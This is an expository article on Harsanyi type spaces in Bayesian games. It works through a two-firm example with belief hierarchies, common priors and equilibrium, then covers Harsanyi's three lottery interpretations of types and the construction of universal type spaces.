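# Harsanyi Type Spaces and What a Player's Type Represents in Bayesian Games

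## What is a type space, and what problem does it solve?

A type space is a mathematical structure that describes what the players of a game believe about facts they are unsure of and about one another's beliefs. It gives each player a set of possible *types* and assigns each type a probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' types. The economist John Harsanyi devised it for games with incomplete information, in which some player does not know part of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered it a major deficiency that game theory had dealt almost entirely with games whose rules every player knows, because the parties to real economic, political and military conflicts often lack that knowledge.

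The formal definition of a type space is short and undisputed, but people disagree about what a type represents in the player who has it. Their disagreement is easier to understand after seeing the definition.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In Harsanyi's own example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on the price it expects from Firm 2, which will probably charge less if its costs are low. So Firm 1 needs a belief about Firm 2's costs. But Firm 2's price also depends on what it expects Firm 1 to charge, and therefore on what it believes about Firm 1's costs, so Firm 1 needs a belief about that belief too. Firm 2 can follow this reasoning, so its price will depend in part on what it thinks Firm 1 believes about Firm 2's costs, and Firm 1 needs a belief about that as well.

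Harsanyi called these first-, second- and third-order expectations, and nothing in the argument ends the sequence. The infinite sequence is now called a belief hierarchy. It consists of a player's beliefs about the basic uncertainty, about others' beliefs about it, and so on. The number of expectations at each order also grows with the number of players. With n players, each player has n − 1 first-order expectations, one about each rival, and (n − 1)² second-order expectations. With ten firms, each firm has nine first-order and eighty-one second-order expectations.

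Each level is also more complex than the one below. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over costs, and a second-order belief is a distribution over such distributions. Harsanyi acknowledged that Robert Aumann had shown how to handle the technical difficulties, but still expected any model built directly on these sequences to be too cumbersome to use.

Harsanyi avoided this problem by imagining that chance makes four draws before the firms choose their prices. For each firm, one draw fixes its costs and financial resources, and another fixes how much it learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of all four draws, but each sees only the outcomes of its own two. That pair of outcomes is the firm's type.

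This turns the firms' problem into one of *imperfect* information, which game theorists already had methods for. Each firm is now like a card player who knows the deck and the rules but cannot see the other hand. The model still includes higher-order beliefs, but nobody has to list them, because anyone who knows the joint distribution and a firm's type can calculate that firm's beliefs at any level.

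### The definitions, with Ann and Bob

A smaller case shows the whole apparatus. Ann and Bob each run a firm that could expand. Demand will be high or low with equal chance. Ann sees which. Bob gets a market report that is right with probability 3/4. The joint probabilities are:

| | Bob's report is "high" | Bob's report is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is high, and Ann sees it | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Demand is low, and Ann sees it | 1/8 | 3/8 |

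Demand here is the *payoff state*, written θ, which is the unknown fact that, together with the players' actions, determines their payoffs. Θ is the set of values θ can take. Harsanyi showed that putting all the uncertainty into payoffs loses no generality, even when a player is unsure which moves a rival has available. Lacking a move is equivalent to having a move that the rival would never use because it always brings a disastrous payoff.

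Each player i has a set of types T_i. Ann has two, which will go by the names Ann-high and Ann-low after what she sees, and Bob has Bob-high and Bob-low after his report. The *belief map* is a function

π_i: T_i → Δ(Θ × T_-i)

where T_-i stands for the types of everyone except i, and Δ of a set stands for all the probability distributions on it. For each type of player i, then, the map supplies one probability distribution over pairs made up of a payoff state and the others' types. A *type space* consists of the type sets and the belief maps. For Ann and Bob it fits in four rows:

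| Type | Belief about demand and the other's type |
|---|---|
| Ann-high | 3/4 on (high, Bob-high), 1/4 on (high, Bob-low) |
| Ann-low | 1/4 on (low, Bob-high), 3/4 on (low, Bob-low) |
| Bob-high | 3/4 on (high, Ann-high), 1/4 on (low, Ann-low) |
| Bob-low | 1/4 on (high, Ann-high), 3/4 on (low, Ann-low) |

Ann's types come with beliefs about Bob's types, which come with beliefs about Ann's. This apparent circularity is harmless because the types are only labels in a table that is already complete.

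All four rows follow from the joint probabilities by conditioning. If Bob's report is "high", the left-hand column applies, and high demand has probability 3/8 out of a total of 4/8, so he believes demand is high with probability 3/4. When a single distribution P over Θ and all the types yields every type's belief this way, with π_i(t_i) = P(· | t_i), the type space has a *common prior*. A type space need not have one. Suppose Ann still thinks the report is right 3/4 of the time, while Bob thinks it is right 9/10 of the time, and each knows the other's opinion. Every type still has a definite belief, but no single table of joint probabilities fits them all. To match Ann's beliefs, the product of the table's two probabilities for a correct report must be 9 times the product of the two for a mistaken report. To match Bob's, it must be 81 times.

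A common prior fits naturally with a two-stage account of the game. At the *ex ante stage* the players have not yet learned their types, and at the *interim stage* each has learned only its own. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses "ex interim" slightly differently, for the time when players have also made their decisions but do not know the others' decisions.) Whether the ex ante stage ever takes place is disputed. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor, and Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, says that in modelling incomplete information there is often no such stage.

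### Unfolding a type

We can derive the belief hierarchy from the four rows by substitution. Summing Bob-high's probabilities over Ann's types gives his first-order belief, which puts probability 3/4 on high demand. Bob-low puts probability 1/4 on high demand. Ann is certain of the true demand either way.

Replacing each of Bob's types in Ann-high's row with the first-order belief just found for that type gives her second-order belief. She is certain that demand is high. She believes with probability 3/4 that Bob assigns high demand probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 that he assigns it probability 1/4.

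Bob-high's third-order belief combines the second-order beliefs of Ann's two types. With probability 3/4 he faces Ann-high, who knows that demand is high and thinks it 3/4 likely that he leans towards "high". With probability 1/4 he faces Ann-low, who knows that demand is low and thinks it 1/4 likely that he leans towards "high". On average, he expects Ann to give probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8 to his leaning towards "high", which he himself knows for sure.

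The step is the same at every level. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, puts it in a general formula, which in the notation used here, with two players, reads

h^(k+1)(t_i)(E) = π_i(t_i)({(θ, t_-i) : (θ, h^k(t_-i)) ∈ E})

Here h^k(t) is the belief of type t up to level k, and E is any set of pairs of a payoff state and a level-k belief of the other player. The probability a type assigns to E at level k+1 is the sum of its probabilities for all the pairs (θ, t_-i) that are in E when t_-i is replaced by its level-k belief. Four rows of fractions therefore determine infinitely many levels of belief for four types.

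The second-order belief has to cover demand and Ann's belief *jointly*. Bob-high gives probability 3/4 to high demand and also 3/4 to Ann's being certain of high demand. Those two numbers alone don't determine whether he thinks Ann is well informed, because they are compatible with her being wrong as much as half the time. His row in the table shows that he gives no weight to her being wrong. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, make the same point about rationality. Suppose a player thinks an opponent is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to expect heads or tails. Whether the player thinks the opponent is rational depends on which choice goes with which expectation, and the separate odds don't specify that.

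Hierarchies that come from types are also coherent, meaning their levels never contradict each other. For example, summing Bob-high's second-order belief over everything Ann might think gives his first-order probability of 3/4 for high demand. Harsanyi had worked without a formal model of the hierarchies themselves, which Mertens and Zamir (1985) later supplied in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*.

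### What the players do

A *Bayesian game* adds to the type space a set of actions for each player and a payoff function u_i(θ, a), where a lists everyone's actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of a player's types. Bonanno (2015) omits θ and makes payoffs depend directly on the profile of types, which is equivalent whenever the types together determine θ, as Ann's types do here.

Let each firm either expand or hold back. Holding back earns 0. Expanding earns the following:

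| | Rival holds back | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is high | 4 | 1 |
| Demand is low | −1 | −4 |

A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a strategy for each player such that every type's action maximizes its expected payoff, given its belief and the others' strategies. In symbols, for every type t_i and every alternative action a_i,

Σ π_i(t_i)(θ, t_-i) · u_i(θ, s_i(t_i), s_-i(t_-i)) ≥ Σ π_i(t_i)(θ, t_-i) · u_i(θ, a_i, s_-i(t_-i))

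with both sums running over all pairs (θ, t_-i). Ann's part is easy: expanding pays her in high demand and loses money in low demand, whatever Bob does. If Ann expands exactly when demand is high, Bob-high expects 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2 from expanding, and Bob-low expects 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (−1) = −1/2. So Ann follows what she sees and Bob follows his report.

Manea gets this definition by treating each type as a separate player, so that Ann-high, Ann-low, Bob-high and Bob-low play a four-player game. We can also calculate Bob's payoffs ex ante, when he chooses a plan for every possible report before any report arrives. Following the report gives him an average payoff of 1/4, always expanding or never expanding gives him 0, and doing the opposite of the report gives him −1/4. The two approaches agree because Bob's ex ante payoff is the average of his types' payoffs, so the best plan contains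 the best action for each type. Under a common prior, they can give different answers only if the prior assigns some type probability zero.

Equilibrium assumes that each player has correct beliefs about the other's strategy. A weaker assumption is that the players are rational and that their rationality is common belief. Something is *common belief* when everyone is certain of it, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on without end. In this example, it is common belief that Ann knows the demand, but it is never common belief that demand is high, even when it is, because Bob is never certain of it.

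Common belief in rationality leads to the *rationalizable* actions, those that survive repeated deletion. In each round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some belief that matches the type's own belief about θ and the others' types and gives weight only to actions not yet deleted. The first round deletes "hold back" for Ann-high and "expand" for Ann-low, but nothing for Bob. If he thought Ann would expand whatever her type, expanding would bring Bob-high 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−4) = −1/4, so he can still justify holding back. If he thought she would never expand, expanding would bring even Bob-low an expected gain of 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × (−1) = 1/4. In the second round, Bob takes Ann's deletions into account, and only the equilibrium actions remain.

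Now suppose instead that Ann learns nothing about demand, and that this is common belief. Bob-high still assigns probability 3/4 to high demand, but Ann has only one type, so her choice cannot vary with demand. Averaged over high and low demand, expanding is worth 3/2 to her if Bob holds back and −3/2 if he expands, so either action can be right for her depending on what she expects him to do. Either action can also be right for Bob, whatever his report, so no action can be ruled out for either player. Bob-high's belief about demand is the same as before, but his belief about *Ann's* belief has changed, and we can no longer predict his action. This is the practical reason for including more than a belief about demand in a type.

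### States instead of types

A second way to write this down goes back to Aumann's work in the 1970s and is more familiar to logicians and computer scientists. It starts with a list of the possible *states of the world*, here one for each of the four cells of the first table. Each player then has a partition of the states, which divides them into groups of states the player cannot tell apart. Ann's groups are the two rows of the table, since she sees demand but not Bob's report. Bob's groups are the two columns. Each player's probabilities within a group take the place of the belief map.

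Bonanno converts states to types by creating one type for each group in a player's partition and giving it the probabilities attached to that group. To convert back, he uses profiles of types as the states and puts two states in the same group for a player when that player's type is the same in both. He treats the two formats as equivalent but finds the one with states simpler and more elegant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a type space always converts into a model of states with the same belief hierarchies. The opposite conversion is more complicated in the encyclopedia's setting, where a state also records what the players choose, but either format works for the example of Ann and Bob.

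### Four readings of a type

The type Bob-high can be interpreted in four ways. It can be a state of mind, made up of what Bob wants and what he believes at every level, which Battigalli calls his "tastes and thoughts". It can be a piece of information Bob has received, here the report that came back "high", as distinct from whatever he concludes from it. It can describe his behaviour, identifying him as the kind of competitor who follows a certain strategy. Or it can be a mathematical device, a label that lets the modeller store a belief hierarchy compactly and corresponds to nothing further in Bob. Bob-high's row in the table is the same under all four interpretations, so the formalism alone does not determine which one applies.

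## What did Harsanyi say a type was?

Harsanyi had two other names for what we now call a type. In Part I of the 1967 paper, he gathers into one vector, c_i, everything player i knows that some other player might not. He calls this the player's "information vector", which suggests something the player has learned. In the next paragraph, "from another point of view", he calls it the player's "attribute vector", which suggests what the player is like. He went on using both names, often with one in brackets after the other.

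### Reducing all ignorance to ignorance of payoffs

Before building the vector, Harsanyi reduces three kinds of uncertainty to uncertainty about payoff functions. Players may not know what physical outcome a combination of strategies will produce, how much someone values an outcome, or which strategies someone has available. If Y gives the physical outcome and X_i gives player i's utility from it, then i's payoff function is U_i = X_i(Y), and anyone unsure of Y or X_i is unsure of U_i. Valuations can be uncertain even when only money is at stake, because rivals may know that a player prefers more money to less without knowing how much risk the player would take to get it. Harsanyi treats an unavailable strategy as an available one with disastrous payoffs, as in the previous section.

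What a player doesn't know can depend on how we describe the strategies. Harsanyi imagines an army that does not know how many firearms of a certain quality the enemy has. If a strategy means firing a given *percentage* of them, the army knows the enemy's options but not how much destruction each would cause. If it means firing a given *number*, the army doesn't know which options the enemy has. Harsanyi treats both cases as uncertainty about payoffs, so it doesn't matter which description we use.

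Harsanyi treats ignorance about what someone else knows in the same way. Suppose Bob is unsure whether Ann can see demand. She can follow the plan "expand if demand is high, otherwise hold back" only if she can see demand, so Harsanyi would count Bob as unsure about Ann's strategies, and therefore about her payoffs. This is convenient, but it turns a fact about Ann's information into a fact about her payoff function, so the formalism can't distinguish the two.

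### How Harsanyi builds the vector

Harsanyi describes the game from the point of view of one of its players, whom he calls j. Player j writes down a payoff function and a probability distribution for everyone, in a form that j thinks everyone knows, and leaves the uncertain parameters blank. Harsanyi then sorts these parameters by who knows them:

| Symbol | What it contains, in player j's opinion |
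|---|---|
| a_0 | Facts about payoffs that no player knows |
| a_i | Facts about any player's payoffs that player i knows and some other player does not |
| b_i | Features of player i's own probability judgements that some or all of the others do not know |
| c_i = (a_i, b_i) | Player i's information vector, or attribute vector |

Facts that everyone knows do not appear in any of these vectors. If every firm in an industry knows that Bob's firm is deeply in debt, the debt is not part of Bob's type, however much it affects his decisions. A type in this sense is much less than a full description of a person. If two players know a fact and a third does not, the fact appears in the vectors of both players who know it.

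Harsanyi then removes a_0 by averaging over it, using each player's own probabilities. In the variation where Ann learns nothing about demand, neither firm knows demand, so it belongs to a_0. After averaging, Bob-high expects 11/4 from expanding if Ann holds back and −1/4 if she expands, while Bob-low expects 1/4 and −11/4. Demand no longer appears in the payoffs, and the two types look like firms with different profits, although they differ only in their beliefs about the market. Harsanyi's averaged payoff function, V_i, therefore depends on b_i, the belief part of the vector, as well as on the payoff parameters.

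Harsanyi calls the remaining vector, c_i, the information vector because it contains all the information player i has beyond what everyone shares. He also calls it the attribute vector because it represents "certain physical, social, and psychological attributes of player i himself". By this he means parameters of the player's payoff function, which can reflect resources as well as tastes, and the main parameters of the player's beliefs about the surrounding world. Each value c_i can take is a possible "type" of player i, and Harsanyi still puts the word in quotation marks.

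Neither name fits the whole vector well. The a_i part can include facts about other people. Ann-high knows that demand is high, and high demand affects Bob's profits as much as hers. The demand is therefore not an attribute of Ann, though her belief about it may be. The b_i part consists of player i's own probability judgements, which player i can know without receiving a message or test result. If Bob is an optimist by temperament, his optimism goes into b_i and therefore counts as part of his "information".

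c_i does not describe the player's behaviour. The player's strategy assigns an action to each type, so the same type could act differently under a different strategy.

Harsanyi also describes types from the viewpoint of one player, j. He repeats "in player j's opinion" at almost every step, and the lists of possible types are j's lists, which another player might draw up differently. His notation for Part III even allows j to decide later that the original vector for player i was too small and to add components to it. At this stage, a type is an entry in one participant's model of the situation. The type spaces of the previous section have no player j, because modern authors assume that all the players share the model. Battigalli explicitly assumes that the situation a Bayesian game represents is "transparent" to the players, meaning that the description is true and commonly believed.

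### The Bayes-equivalence postulate

So far the vectors are just unknown quantities, and nobody has drawn them from anything. Harsanyi's next step is to compare the original game with a second one in which chance determines all the vectors, using a joint probability distribution R* that every player knows. The second game is *Bayes-equivalent* to the original for player j if both games have the same strategies, the same possible vectors and the same payoff functions V_i, and if for every player i

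R_i(c_-i | c_i) = R*(c_-i | c_i)

The left side is the subjective probability that player i, with vector c_i, assigns to the other players' vectors. The right side is the probability of those vectors under the random draw, given c_i. R* is the common prior from the previous section.

Harsanyi then postulates that two Bayes-equivalent games are game-theoretically equivalent for player j, and that j should follow the same decision rule in both. He derives this from the "Bayesian hypothesis" that players assign subjective probabilities to whatever they don't know and maximize their expected payoff. Such a player treats a subjective probability of 3/4 the same as a known chance of 3/4, so whether a real lottery took place doesn't affect the player's decision.

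This assumes that people don't care how they came by their odds. Someone who would rather bet on an urn with known proportions of red and black balls than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins, does not satisfy the hypothesis. Harsanyi says it is often convenient to regard a player's subjective probabilities as personal estimates of objective frequencies. That makes the substitution feel natural when there are frequencies to estimate, as with the costs of firms in a large industry, but it helps less when the situation happens only once.

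The postulate also applies only if R* exists. Harsanyi acknowledges this and leaves the question to Part III, where he calls a game "consistent" if it has such a distribution and "inconsistent" otherwise.

Harsanyi also makes a less obvious assumption about what the players will do. He requires subjective probabilities only for variables that don't depend on the players' strategy choices, such as costs and beliefs. Player j's expectations about rivals' actions must come from elsewhere, in practice from a solution concept for the second game, such as equilibrium. But if j can form a subjective probability for Bob's costs, it isn't clear why j can't form one for Bob's price and choose the best reply. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* takes the subjective view further than Harsanyi did, and criticizes the search for solution concepts for blurring the difference between how people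 should play and how they do play. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* also calls the relation between Harsanyi's equilibrium and subjective probability theory controversial. The Bayesian hypothesis alone seems to support a weaker claim than Harsanyi's postulate: *if* j already has a view about how each type of rival will act, a real lottery and an imagined one give j the same best reply.

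Harsanyi notes that the equivalence holds for player j, given the functions that j attributes to everyone, but may fail for player k, who might attribute different functions.

Even where the postulate holds, it concerns choices, and players can have reason to make the same choices in two games whose types represent different things. Battigalli distinguishes genuine incomplete information from asymmetric information about an initial chance move. He says the same mathematical structure can represent both, but the differences in interpretation are important. In a card game, a type is a hand dealt to a player who was already at the table. When two firms don't know each other's costs, there need not have been any chance move that assigned those costs.

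### Three accounts of the draw

Harsanyi offers three models of how players get their types. All three use the same distribution R*, but a type is something different in each.

In the *random-vector model*, just described, chance determines a vector for each of the n players, so a type is something that happens to a player. Harsanyi thought this unrealistic in one respect, because it seems to imply that each player exists for some time, however short, before having any particular attributes. That is harmless for a hand of cards, but it is odd for a firm's cost structure and odder still for a person's tastes, because the player would have to exist before having any preferences.

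In the *prior-lottery model*, chance selects the players themselves. Each role in the game has a population of potential players with different attributes, and those with the same attribute vector form an "attribute class". Here a type is a kind of individual. The lottery selects a whole group of players at once, because the draws for different roles need not be independent. For Ann and Bob, we could imagine a lottery that selects one of eight pairs of firms. Demand is high in four pairs and low in the other four, and in each set of four Bob's report is correct in three pairs and wrong in one.

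Harsanyi considered this model the best representation of the social process that produces a real situation of incomplete information. He describes it as what a "properly informed observer" would see, meaning someone who has exactly the information that all the players share. In the example, the observer knows the table of joint probabilities and the payoffs but doesn't know what Ann saw or what Bob's report says. R* is therefore the observer's probability distribution, and a player who already knows their own type doesn't need to hold it as a current belief. The model's weakness is formal, because a game by definition has a fixed set of players before any chance move, so a process that starts by choosing the players does not count as a game.

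The population story also changes Harsanyi's example of the two competing firms. When he introduces it, one of the random events fixes how much information a firm obtains about its rival. When he returns to it for the prior lottery, the firm's vector instead contains its costs, its financial resources and its facilities for collecting information. A research department is a plausible attribute of a firm, but a type has to determine what the firm believes today, and a research department doesn't. Two firms with identical research departments can receive opposite reports on the same rival and then hold opposite beliefs. To make the population story work, we would have to define a "kind of firm" partly by the reports it happened to receive.

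The economist Reinhard Selten suggested the third model to Harsanyi privately. In the *posterior-lottery model*, or *Selten game*, every type is a player. If player i's vector can take k_i values, then k_i people share the role of player i, and the total number of players is

K = k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n

For Ann and Bob, K is 4. All K players choose strategies before a lottery picks one player from each role to be active. The active players receive the payoffs from their choices, and the rest receive zero. This model is unrealistic in a different way, because the K − n additional players are fictitious. But nobody has to exist without attributes, since each player can know their own vector from the beginning.

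Harsanyi adds that the timing of the lottery is not essential. It could take place before anyone chooses, as long as the active players don't learn which opponents they face. Selten's model is distinctive because it counts the inactive players as players.

The three models differ on whether Bob-high could have been Bob-low. In the random-vector model he could have, because Bob is one person who might have drawn the other vector. In the prior-lottery model he could not, because a different individual would have had Bob's role if the type had been low. In the Selten game, Bob-high and Bob-low are separate players who both exist, and either might have been left out of the game. These differences don't affect Bob-high's best action, which is presumably why Harsanyi felt free to move between the models.

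### Where the models stop being equivalent

Harsanyi calls the three models "essentially" equivalent, on the grounds that the payoff functions, the players' information and the probability of every event are essentially the same in each. He is right for the purpose of finding a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The Selten game multiplies each type's expected payoffs by the probability that the type is active, which leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. Each of Bob's types is active with probability 1/2, so the 1/2 that Bob-high expects from expanding when Ann follows demand becomes 1/4. Dividing by the probability of being active restores the original payoff.

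The differences begin when we convert the random-vector game into its *normal form*, where each player chooses a complete plan and receives an expected payoff averaged over all their types. *Matrix Expression of Bayesian Game* (2021) still presents the "Harsanyi conversion" and the "Selten conversion" as separate ways of turning a Bayesian game into one with complete information. In the Selten conversion, the player already knows their type. Averaging causes no problem when we look for an equilibrium, as Bob's case showed earlier. Harsanyi worried about other solution concepts, because the normal form seems to assume that players can commit themselves before they know their types.

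A bargaining example illustrates the problem. Suppose that exactly one of two farmers will have a good harvest, worth 100, and the other will have nothing, with equal chances. Each values an amount x at √x. Averaged over both possibilities, an agreement to split the harvest is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each farmer, while having no agreement is worth 5. A theory of bargaining applied to the normal form would recommend the split. But if the farmers already know their own harvests when they bargain, the lucky one will refuse, because he gets 10 without an agreement and 7.1 with it. Both farmers would agree to the split only before they had types, so if there was never such a time, the theory recommends an agreement they would not make.

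Harsanyi's remedy is the *semi-normal form*, in which players still choose complete plans, but each plan has a separate expected payoff for each type. Bob's plan of following his report is worth 1/4 in the normal form, but in the semi-normal form it is worth 1/2 to Bob-high and 0 to Bob-low. Harsanyi postulates that the semi-normal form contains enough information to solve any Bayesian game. In effect, he keeps the random-vector model but no longer lets players act before they have a type.

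The models also differ when the players' beliefs are inconsistent. In the earlier example where Bob trusts his report 9/10 of the time and Ann only 3/4, there is no R*, so the random-vector game does not exist and there are no population proportions for a properly informed observer to know. Selten pointed out that his model still works, because each of the four players can judge the likely opponents by their own probabilities. If Ann follows demand, Bob-high expects 9/10 − 1/10 = 4/5 from expanding and Bob-low expects −4/5, so Bob still follows his report. Maschler (1997), in *Games of Incomplete Information*, calls the players who represent types "agents" and the game they play the "agent-form game".

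This is evidence that the lottery isn't what gives a type its meaning. Bob-high has definite beliefs and a definite best action whether or not anyone could have drawn him from a known distribution. The lottery is still useful because it explains where consistent beliefs might come from and makes the game easier to analyse.

### How "type" became the standard word

Both of Harsanyi's longer names eventually fell out of use. According to Myerson (2004), in *Comments on "Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, I–III"*, Harsanyi and later authors adopted "type" at the suggestion of the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Harsanyi was among the game theorists who advised the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. Aumann and Maschler wrote their papers from those years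 under contract to the same agency.

Their starting point was gradual disarmament. According to the synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, neither side knew what an agreement would be worth *to itself*, because it was unsure of the other side's arsenal and weapons technology. Here one side's type affects the other side's payoff, which Harsanyi's V_i allows by including everyone's vectors. An arsenal is a physical attribute, and its owner knows what it contains while the rival doesn't. There is little reason here to choose between "attribute" and "information", and a short word like "type" that covers both is useful.

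The word "type" could mean either the attribute vector or the information vector. In Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a type represents a player's utility function and beliefs about the other players' types, which is close to Harsanyi's attribute vector. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (2025) credits Harsanyi with a "type-centered" approach and uses the information vector meaning, identifying each type with an information set, a group of states that the player cannot tell apart.

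## Can every hierarchy of beliefs be written as a type?

We can unfold any type into a belief hierarchy, as Bob-high's row showed. Harsanyi's method also depends on the converse, because a theory stated in terms of types would leave out any player whose hierarchy no type can represent. Harsanyi did not prove the converse. According to *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017), he left open whether we can construct a type from the infinite regress and whether a single type space can contain every belief players might have about the basic uncertainty and about each other.

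Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, explain why both hierarchies and types matter. A hierarchy describes beliefs explicitly, in terms of the basic uncertainty alone, so it is clear what all the possible hierarchies are. But a hierarchy is an infinite list of probability distributions, and a player needs a single distribution to calculate an expected payoff. A type supplies that distribution, but only within a particular type space, so "all possible types" has no clear meaning. A modeller who chooses one type space may miss types that appear only in a larger one.

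### Building the hierarchies

Take two players who are uncertain about the same set X. For Ann and Bob, X is Θ, which contains high and low demand. Now define

X^0 = X

X^k = X^(k−1) × Δ(X^(k−1))

An element of X^1 is a demand level paired with the other player's first-order belief. An element of X^2 adds the other player's second-order belief, and so on. A player's belief of order k is a probability distribution p^k on X^(k−1), and the hierarchy is the sequence (p^1, p^2, p^3, …).

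With two demand levels, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of high demand. X^1 is therefore a pair of line segments, one for each demand level, and a second-order belief is a probability distribution over them. Bob-high's second-order belief puts 3/4 on (high, 1) and 1/4 on (low, 0), because he thinks Ann is certain of the true demand level. The spaces grow quickly, since describing a general distribution over two line segments already takes infinitely many numbers.

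Second-order beliefs are defined on X × Δ(X), and not on Δ(X) alone, because a player's best action can depend on how the two parts fit together. As we saw, Bob-high's 3/4 for high demand and 3/4 for Ann's being certain of it leave open how often she is wrong. Here are two joint beliefs with those totals:

| | Ann is always right | Ann is wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is high, Ann is certain it is high | 3/4 | 1/2 |
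| Demand is high, Ann is certain it is low | 0 | 1/4 |
| Demand is low, Ann is certain it is high | 0 | 1/4 |
| Demand is low, Ann is certain it is low | 1/4 | 0 |

In the original expansion game, Bob's expected payoff from expanding is 1/2 under either belief, because Ann's expansion lowers his payoff by 3 whatever the demand. Now suppose he loses 10 instead of 4 when both expand into low demand. If he thinks Ann is always right, he expects this never to happen, so his expected payoff is still 1/2. If he thinks she is wrong half the time, his expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × (−10) = −1, so he should not expand.

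In this notation, a hierarchy is *coherent*, with no contradictions between its levels, if

marg p^k = p^(k−1) for every k ≥ 2

where "marg" is the marginal on X^(k−2), the distribution left after summing over everything p^k covers that p^(k−1) does not. Someone whose first-order belief gives high demand 3/4, but whose second-order belief gives it 1/2 in total, is incoherent. No type can have such beliefs, since a type's levels all come from one distribution.

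### From infinitely many beliefs to one

Suppose Bob's hierarchy is coherent. He has a belief about demand and Ann's first-order belief, another that adds her second-order belief, and so on through every finite level. But he needs a single belief about demand and Ann's *entire* hierarchy, because her action might depend on all of it. For example, she might expand only if it is common belief that demand is high, which no finite number of levels can establish.

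Kolmogorov's extension theorem, from probability theory, supplies the missing belief. A familiar use of it concerns coin tosses. If we specify probabilities for the first toss, for the first two tosses, for the first three and so on, and these never contradict each other, then exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses agrees with all of them. Ann's levels of belief take the place of the tosses. Write H^0 for the set of all hierarchies and H^1 for the coherent ones. The theorem gives a function

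f: H^1 → Δ(X × H^0)

which turns each coherent hierarchy into one belief about X and the other player's hierarchy. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out the proof that f is one-to-one and onto, and that both f and its inverse are continuous. So coherent hierarchies and beliefs about the other player's hierarchy are the same thing in two notations.

This is almost a type space, but H^0 appears on the right where H^1 should be. As Dekel and Siniscalchi point out, because f is onto, some coherent hierarchies give positive probability to the other player being incoherent. Bob could be coherent himself while giving probability 1/10 to an Ann whose second-order belief contradicts her first-order belief. That Ann has no single belief about Bob's hierarchy, so she can't be a type.

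The remedy is to require common belief in coherence. Keep the coherent hierarchies that are certain the other player is coherent, then those that are certain the other player passes this stricter test, and continue:

H^(k+1) = {h in H^k : f(h)(X × H^k) = 1}

Let H* be the set of hierarchies that survive every round. Restricted to H*, f becomes a one-to-one and onto function

g: H* → Δ(X × H*)

This has the form of the belief map π_i: T_i → Δ(Θ × T_-i), with hierarchies as the types. Each hierarchy in H* is therefore itself a type, in a type space built from X alone.

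Unfolding maps every other type space on X into this one by sending each type to its hierarchy, which is always in H*. Ann and Bob's four types become four points of H*, and each point assigns probability 1 to the pair of points that represent the other player's types. The map preserves demand and beliefs, but it merges any types that share a hierarchy.

A type space is *universal* if every type space on the same X can be mapped into it in exactly one way that preserves the payoff state and the beliefs. Heifetz and Samet give a short argument that there can be only one such space, apart from relabelling. If there were two, each would map into the other. Applying one map and then the other would give a map from a universal space to itself that preserves the payoff state and the beliefs. The only such map is the identity, so the two maps are inverses.

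### What the different proofs assume

The extension theorem doesn't hold for every X, so work on the result has largely consisted of weakening the assumptions about X. The earliest versions came from Böge and his co-authors. In *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, Heifetz credits the construction for compact spaces, such as a closed interval of possible costs from 0 to 100, to Armbruster and Böge, Böge and Eisele, and Mertens and Zamir. Böge's papers with his co-authors went largely unnoticed, and most authors now cite Mertens and Zamir.

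Oyama presents Brandenburger and Dekel's 1993 version, which works for *Polish* spaces. These have a notion of distance, contain all their limit points and have a countable set of points that includes some arbitrarily close to any point in the space. The real line is Polish but not compact, so this version covers costs with no upper bound. Heifetz assumes only that X is *Hausdorff*, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, but he requires beliefs to be *regular*, meaning that a compact set inside any event carries nearly all of that event's probability. His motivating example is a parameter between 0 and 1. The players jointly see a signal about it, which might leave them with a set of possible values that is neither compact nor Polish.

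In a 1998 paper, Heifetz and Samet dropped topology and assumed only that X comes with a list of events that can have probabilities. Without topology they could not use the extension theorem, so instead of constructing hierarchies, they took every type in every type space on X, wrote out its hierarchy, and put all these hierarchies into one set. Each hierarchy in the set comes from a type, so a single distribution already generates all its levels. They proved that this set is a universal type space.

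| Work | What it assumes about X | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Armbruster and Böge; Böge and Eisele (1979) | Compact | The space of hierarchies is a type space of Harsanyi's kind |
| Mertens and Zamir (1985) | Compact | The coherent hierarchies form a universal type space, which finite spaces can approximate |
| Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) | Polish | Coherence and common belief in it are enough to give the universal space |
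| Heifetz, 1993 | Hausdorff, with regular beliefs | The coherent hierarchies form a type space |
| Heifetz and Samet, 1998 | Only a list of events | A universal type space exists, but may not contain every coherent hierarchy |

For a game with finitely many payoff states, such as Ann and Bob's, any of these proofs will do.

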